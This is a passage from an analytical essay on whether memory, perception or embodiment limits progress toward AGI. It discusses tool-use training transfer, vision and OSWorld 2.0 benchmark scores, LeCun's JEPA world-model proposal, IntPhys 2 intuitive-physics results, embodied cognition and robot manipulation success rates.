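Varied training tasks also help. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), training on varied synthetic tasks improved scores on three tests of general tool use, while training on only code and search did not. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that training on about 2,000 synthetic tool-use tasks raised a score for retail customer service from 74.0% to 83.8%. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 programming tasks improved a model's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points, though all six were also about programming.

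So practice carries over, most reliably to similar work. None of these experiments tested a skill whose feedback comes months later and only once, the case that worries Patel. *RLPR* (2025) extends this kind of training to subjects without a reliable checker by using the probability the model gives to a reference answer. But someone still has to supply that answer, and a negotiation doesn't have one.

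### What better memory would add

Suppose the first sales agent loses its records after every negotiation. It begins each negotiation with all 808 rules still possible, so after ten years it is no better than on its first day. A notes file would fix this, but it would barely help the second agent, because ten records cover about 0.1% of that agent's combinations.

Current models resemble the first agent on some problems and the second on others. Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, so a way to keep such discoveries could help it a lot. But most of the models that Yen and colleagues tested eventually did worse as they were given more examples. A larger store wouldn't have helped them, because they already had access to every record.

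Shared memory can partly make up for slow learning. If the wholesaler's software supplier ran a thousand copies of the second agent at different firms, the copies would gain experience from ten thousand negotiations in a month. Cursor already learns from its users in roughly this way. Patel complains that most of this experience is wasted. He says 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users but does little to improve the model, and he compares this to never allowing a brilliant graduate student to take an internship. But shared memory, like Cursor's shared weights, wouldn't teach the agent much about one unusual buyer.

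Sutskever wants AI to have both abilities. He says people know very little compared with what AGI is supposed to know, and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that would learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Memory alone wouldn't enable today's models to learn a job this way. It would help them most where they can already find the pattern from a few examples, or where thousands of copies encounter the same problem.

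## Do perception and the lack of a body matter more?

Besides a good way of learning, Sutskever's 15-year-old would bring to her first job years of looking at things, picking them up and finding her way around. Language models learn mostly from text, and this might hold them back in any of three ways. They may perceive images, video and space poorly. They may perceive them well enough but lack a usable model of how physical things behave. Or intelligence may require a body that acts on the world, in which case no amount of video would be enough. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

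### What models can see

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared six leading models with people and with specialist vision programs. These are some of the scores, out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
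| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 |
| Identifying cells and tissue under a microscope | 23.8 | 23.1 | 82.0 |

Astra reads as well as people do and is slightly better with charts, which covers most of what the bookkeeper looks at. Models' spatial reasoning has also improved quickly. On MindCube, a test of remembering a space from several views, Khoja and Hiscott report 38.8% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 50.0% of problems that require imagining objects in space, compared with about 79% for people. These tests differ, so the scores don't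 form a single trend, but Astra's 4.5-point gap in three dimensions is small by the standards of a year earlier.

The microscope result is the worst in the table. Models could often locate a cell's nucleus but not identify its type, which is close to the problem the biologist described to Patel at dinner. A specialist program scored 57.1, which gives some support to both sides of their argument, because training for the task helps a lot but still leaves the program well short of people.

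A model that misreads an image can also seem to reason poorly. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when given written descriptions of the patterns. Enlarging an ARC-AGI puzzle without changing its logic also lowered models' scores. So perception probably explains some of the failures blamed on reasoning. But it can't explain why the research agents ignored their reviewers, because those reviews were text.

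### An afternoon of office work

Using a computer tests perception and action together, because the agent must look at a screen and decide where to click. Amodei's example of rapid progress was the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on a verified version of it. XLANG Lab and its collaborators then built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, get an employee's details from an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives partway through and changes the task.

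Opus 4.8, the best agent tested, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the partial score gives credit for each one passed, while full completion requires passing all of them. An agent with a 94% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would have a partial score of 94% but would fully complete only 0.94²⁷, or 19%, of its tasks. An agent that completed a fifth of the tasks and passed no checkpoints on the rest would score about 20% on both measures. If every task counts equally, Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't fully complete, since (54.8 − 20.6)/79.4 = 0.43.

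So one agent's partial score can't be compared with another's completion rate, and a score of 54.8% doesn't mean that an agent can do half of office work, because partly correct work can still fail, as when a claim is rejected for having the wrong amount on it. Scores of the same kind can also mislead if the agents have different tools. For example, the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can run commands directly on the machine, while most of the agents it is compared with can only click and type.

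Poor perception doesn't seem to be the main problem here. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents handled basic clicking and typing well, but they dropped constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped their final checks. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own mistakes. The researchers think progress depends partly on agents keeping a model of the task in memory for longer. This is mostly memory within one task, which notes from last month wouldn't supply. But long-term memory would help too, because a clerk who had filed twenty such claims would already know where to find the employee's details.

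### LeCun's case against learning from text

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models are the wrong starting point. In his April lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. He answers that language is simple and the world is messy. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and that it can't get one by predicting text.

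The obvious alternative would be to predict video frame by frame, but this works badly. Suppose a ball hits a post and is equally likely to end up one metre to the right (+1) or one metre to the left (−1). If training penalises the square of the error, the best prediction *ŷ* minimises

½(*ŷ* − 1)² + ½(*ŷ* + 1)² = *ŷ*² + 1,

which is lowest at *ŷ* = 0, where the ball never goes. In a video, this comes out as a blur. A language model avoids the problem by giving a probability to every possible next token, but there are far too many possible next frames for that.

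LeCun's solution is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *f* turns what the system sees, *x*, into a more abstract list of numbers, and a predictor *p* uses that list and an action *a* to predict the encoding of what comes next, *y*. Training reduces the distance

*d*( *p*(*f*(*x*), *a*), *f*(*y*) ).

The system never has to predict the picture itself, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. But the encoder could also leave out everything and give every scene the same numbers. Its predictions would then be perfect but useless, so JEPAs need an extra rule that forces the encoder to keep information.

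The system can then plan by trying out actions in its model and choosing those whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun wants it to do this at several levels. For example, someone in New York who wants to be in Paris first plans to reach the airport, and only later plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi. LeCun says agents built on language models can't imagine the effects of their actions like this. These agents also write out their reasoning, and in Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, LeCun dismisses this as a very inefficient way to approach real reasoning.

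Whether or not the approach is inefficient, it has worked better than LeCun's argument suggests. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is hard to explain unless it can predict what a move will change. Those games use simple coloured grids, though, and LeCun's objection is much stronger for a physical setting such as a kitchen.

He also argues from the quantity of data, estimating that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text in a language model's training set. This argument has the same weakness as the forum post's calculation, because blind people are intelligent without that data.

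Persistent memory is also on LeCun's list of missing abilities, but he doesn't explicitly rank it. The lecture names it after understanding the environment and before reasoning and planning. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he likewise mentions world models and intuitive physics first and memory next. List order is only weak evidence of how he ranks these abilities. His design is better evidence, because he builds the whole system around the world model and treats memory as a component that serves it. He probably thinks that a system with an excellent memory and no world model would still lack the most important component. LeCun has a company, AMI Labs, to build his alternative, and Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $3.5 billion.

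### Can a ball roll through a brick?

Psychologists test babies' understanding of physics by showing them something impossible and measuring how long they stare. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea for AI. In one of its scenes, a silver ball rolls down a path. The ball should bounce off if a brick is in the way and roll straight on if there isn't one. Swapping the two endings produces two impossible videos. Since each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a system can't succeed just by learning that one kind of motion looks odd.

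People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly, while the best systems scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, and Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind LeCun recommends, scored 57.5%. These are each system's best results from several runs, so they slightly overstate its usual performance. The earlier V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test, which used very simple scenes, but only 53.8% on the new one.

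Khoja and Hiscott expected that ordinary engineering might improve these scores a lot. So far it mostly hasn't, at least in the models tested. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) found that four open models scored 48–50% when they just watched the videos and answered. One of them judged nearly every video possible. By default the models saw only one frame a second, which can't have helped with fast events. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers about videos and found a similar weakness. The models relied more on what they had memorised in training than on what the video contained. Jon made the same kind of mistake when he said he had taken the lift as usual.

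Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, scored 93.3% with four programs that had learned only from still images. The system saw a possible and an impossible video together and had to choose between them, which is easier than judging a single video. As a video plays, each program's description of the scene changes from frame to frame, and impossible events tend to make it change more erratically. Each program alone was right 59–62% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one program would be right in about 97% of cases, so scoring 93.3% requires the most confident program to be right nearly whenever any of them is. That would be remarkable, and it needs replication. Internò and colleagues don't claim that the programs understand physics. Their measure gives the same result when a video runs backwards, so it couldn't tell a breaking glass from one that reassembles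 itself.

A JEPA's prediction error is also a flawed measure of surprise. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. Stopping is normal above the platform and impossible above the gap, but V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped in either setting. A cut-off for "impossible" that they chose using separate scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos. The model's internal numbers contained a little information about which events were possible, enough for about 58% accuracy.

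More realistic data hasn't fixed this yet. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes JEPA-style models trained on BabyView, a collection of videos filmed from young children's point of view. Their accuracy rose only to the mid-50s on the original IntPhys and stayed near 50% on another older test. The collection holds far less video than a child sees in four years. But a child also pushes objects, and the opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises the possibility that watching isn't enough.

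Nobody seems to have published an IntPhys 2 score for Astra, which might do far better given how much it improved at spatial reasoning. For now, this is the widest measured gap between people and AI on something every child can do. It's much less clear how many office jobs depend on that ability.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argued in the 1970s that skilled people see what matters in a situation without applying rules. They see a door handle as something to pull because they have hands and want to get through. A machine without a body would have to decide which of countless facts about the handle were relevant. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson later argued that even abstract ideas come from bodily experience. On this view, a system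 that has never balanced or dropped anything has only a second-hand grasp of what it means to balance accounts or for sales to fall.

A 1963 experiment gives the view some support. Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Later, when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, the kittens that had walked put out their paws and those that had ridden didn't. Evidently, seeing wasn't enough to teach the riders to guide their movements by sight. But that skill is much narrower than general intelligence.

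The strongest reply is that some people have had very little control over their bodies since birth and are plainly intelligent. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had cerebral palsy and could barely move anything but his head and eyes. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead, published a book of poems at 15 and won the Whitbread Book of the Year at 22. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that can prevent them from ever walking, commonly score in the normal range on intelligence tests. If thinking depended on handling objects and moving around, these children should have great difficulty thinking.

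A defender of embodiment can answer that Nolan still had a body. He felt touch and hunger, moved his eyes to look at what interested him, and could get other people to act for him. He also had a brain that evolved to control limbs. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves a much weaker claim, that a mind needs some senses and some way to affect the world and observe the result. A programming agent that runs its code and reads the error message already has a limited form of this.

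### Clearing the table

Physical work needs a body, whether or not intelligence does. Developers now build many robots by further training a model that handles images and language to produce movements, so that the robot can try to follow an instruction in a room it has never seen. LeCun says in his lecture that current robots are nowhere near as intelligent as a ten-year-old, who can load a dishwasher without practising first.

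In June 2025, Meta reported that, after training on 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms that picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings with a success rate of 65–80%. At 80% per object, a robot would clear ten things from a table without retries only 11% of the time. Robots may well have improved since then. In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, Astra reached its target in 78% of attempts to find objects in simulated homes, and the other models in 48–70%, but these tests didn't involve handling real objects.

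How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work", taken literally, includes nursing, cooking and building. By that standard, robotics is probably a larger obstacle than memory, because better memory would not stop a robot from dropping things. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, and under a definition like theirs the body hardly matters. Perception would still matter, but mainly for certain jobs. For example, Astra's weakness at video is a real problem for Patel's editor but barely affects the bookkeeper.

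### Remembering what it saw

Adding vision or a body would make the memory problem harder, because video fills a context window quickly. Suppose a model uses 250 tokens for each frame and sees one frame a second. A million-token window then holds about 67 minutes of video. At 24 frames a second, which a system might need to follow a falling cup, it holds less than three minutes. An eight-hour shift at one frame a second takes 7.2 million tokens, nearly as many as the food wholesaler's half-year of text. Bordes and colleagues ran into this limit when they showed people ten ordinary videos before the test, because the models couldn't take in that many.

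Stored experience can also help a model interpret what it sees. Wang and colleagues turned 3,482 training videos into written records of what happened and which physical rule applied, then gave models a description of each new video and the records most relevant to it. One model's score on a test called GRASP rose from 48% to 58%. On IntPhys 2, the four models improved only to 50–54%. Records of past events are little use to a model that fails to notice a relevant object in the new video.

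A household robot would also need to remember its surroundings. Some of this is easy. Robot vacuum cleaners already save a floor plan, and even H.M. managed to remember one. Keeping track of the scissors is harder because people move them, so the robot's notes would go out of date, just as the bakery's would. The kind of knowledge that Javed's patients had to regain is harder still. If a kitchen drawer sticks, the robot could save a note to lift it slightly while pulling, but it would still have to learn how much to lift.
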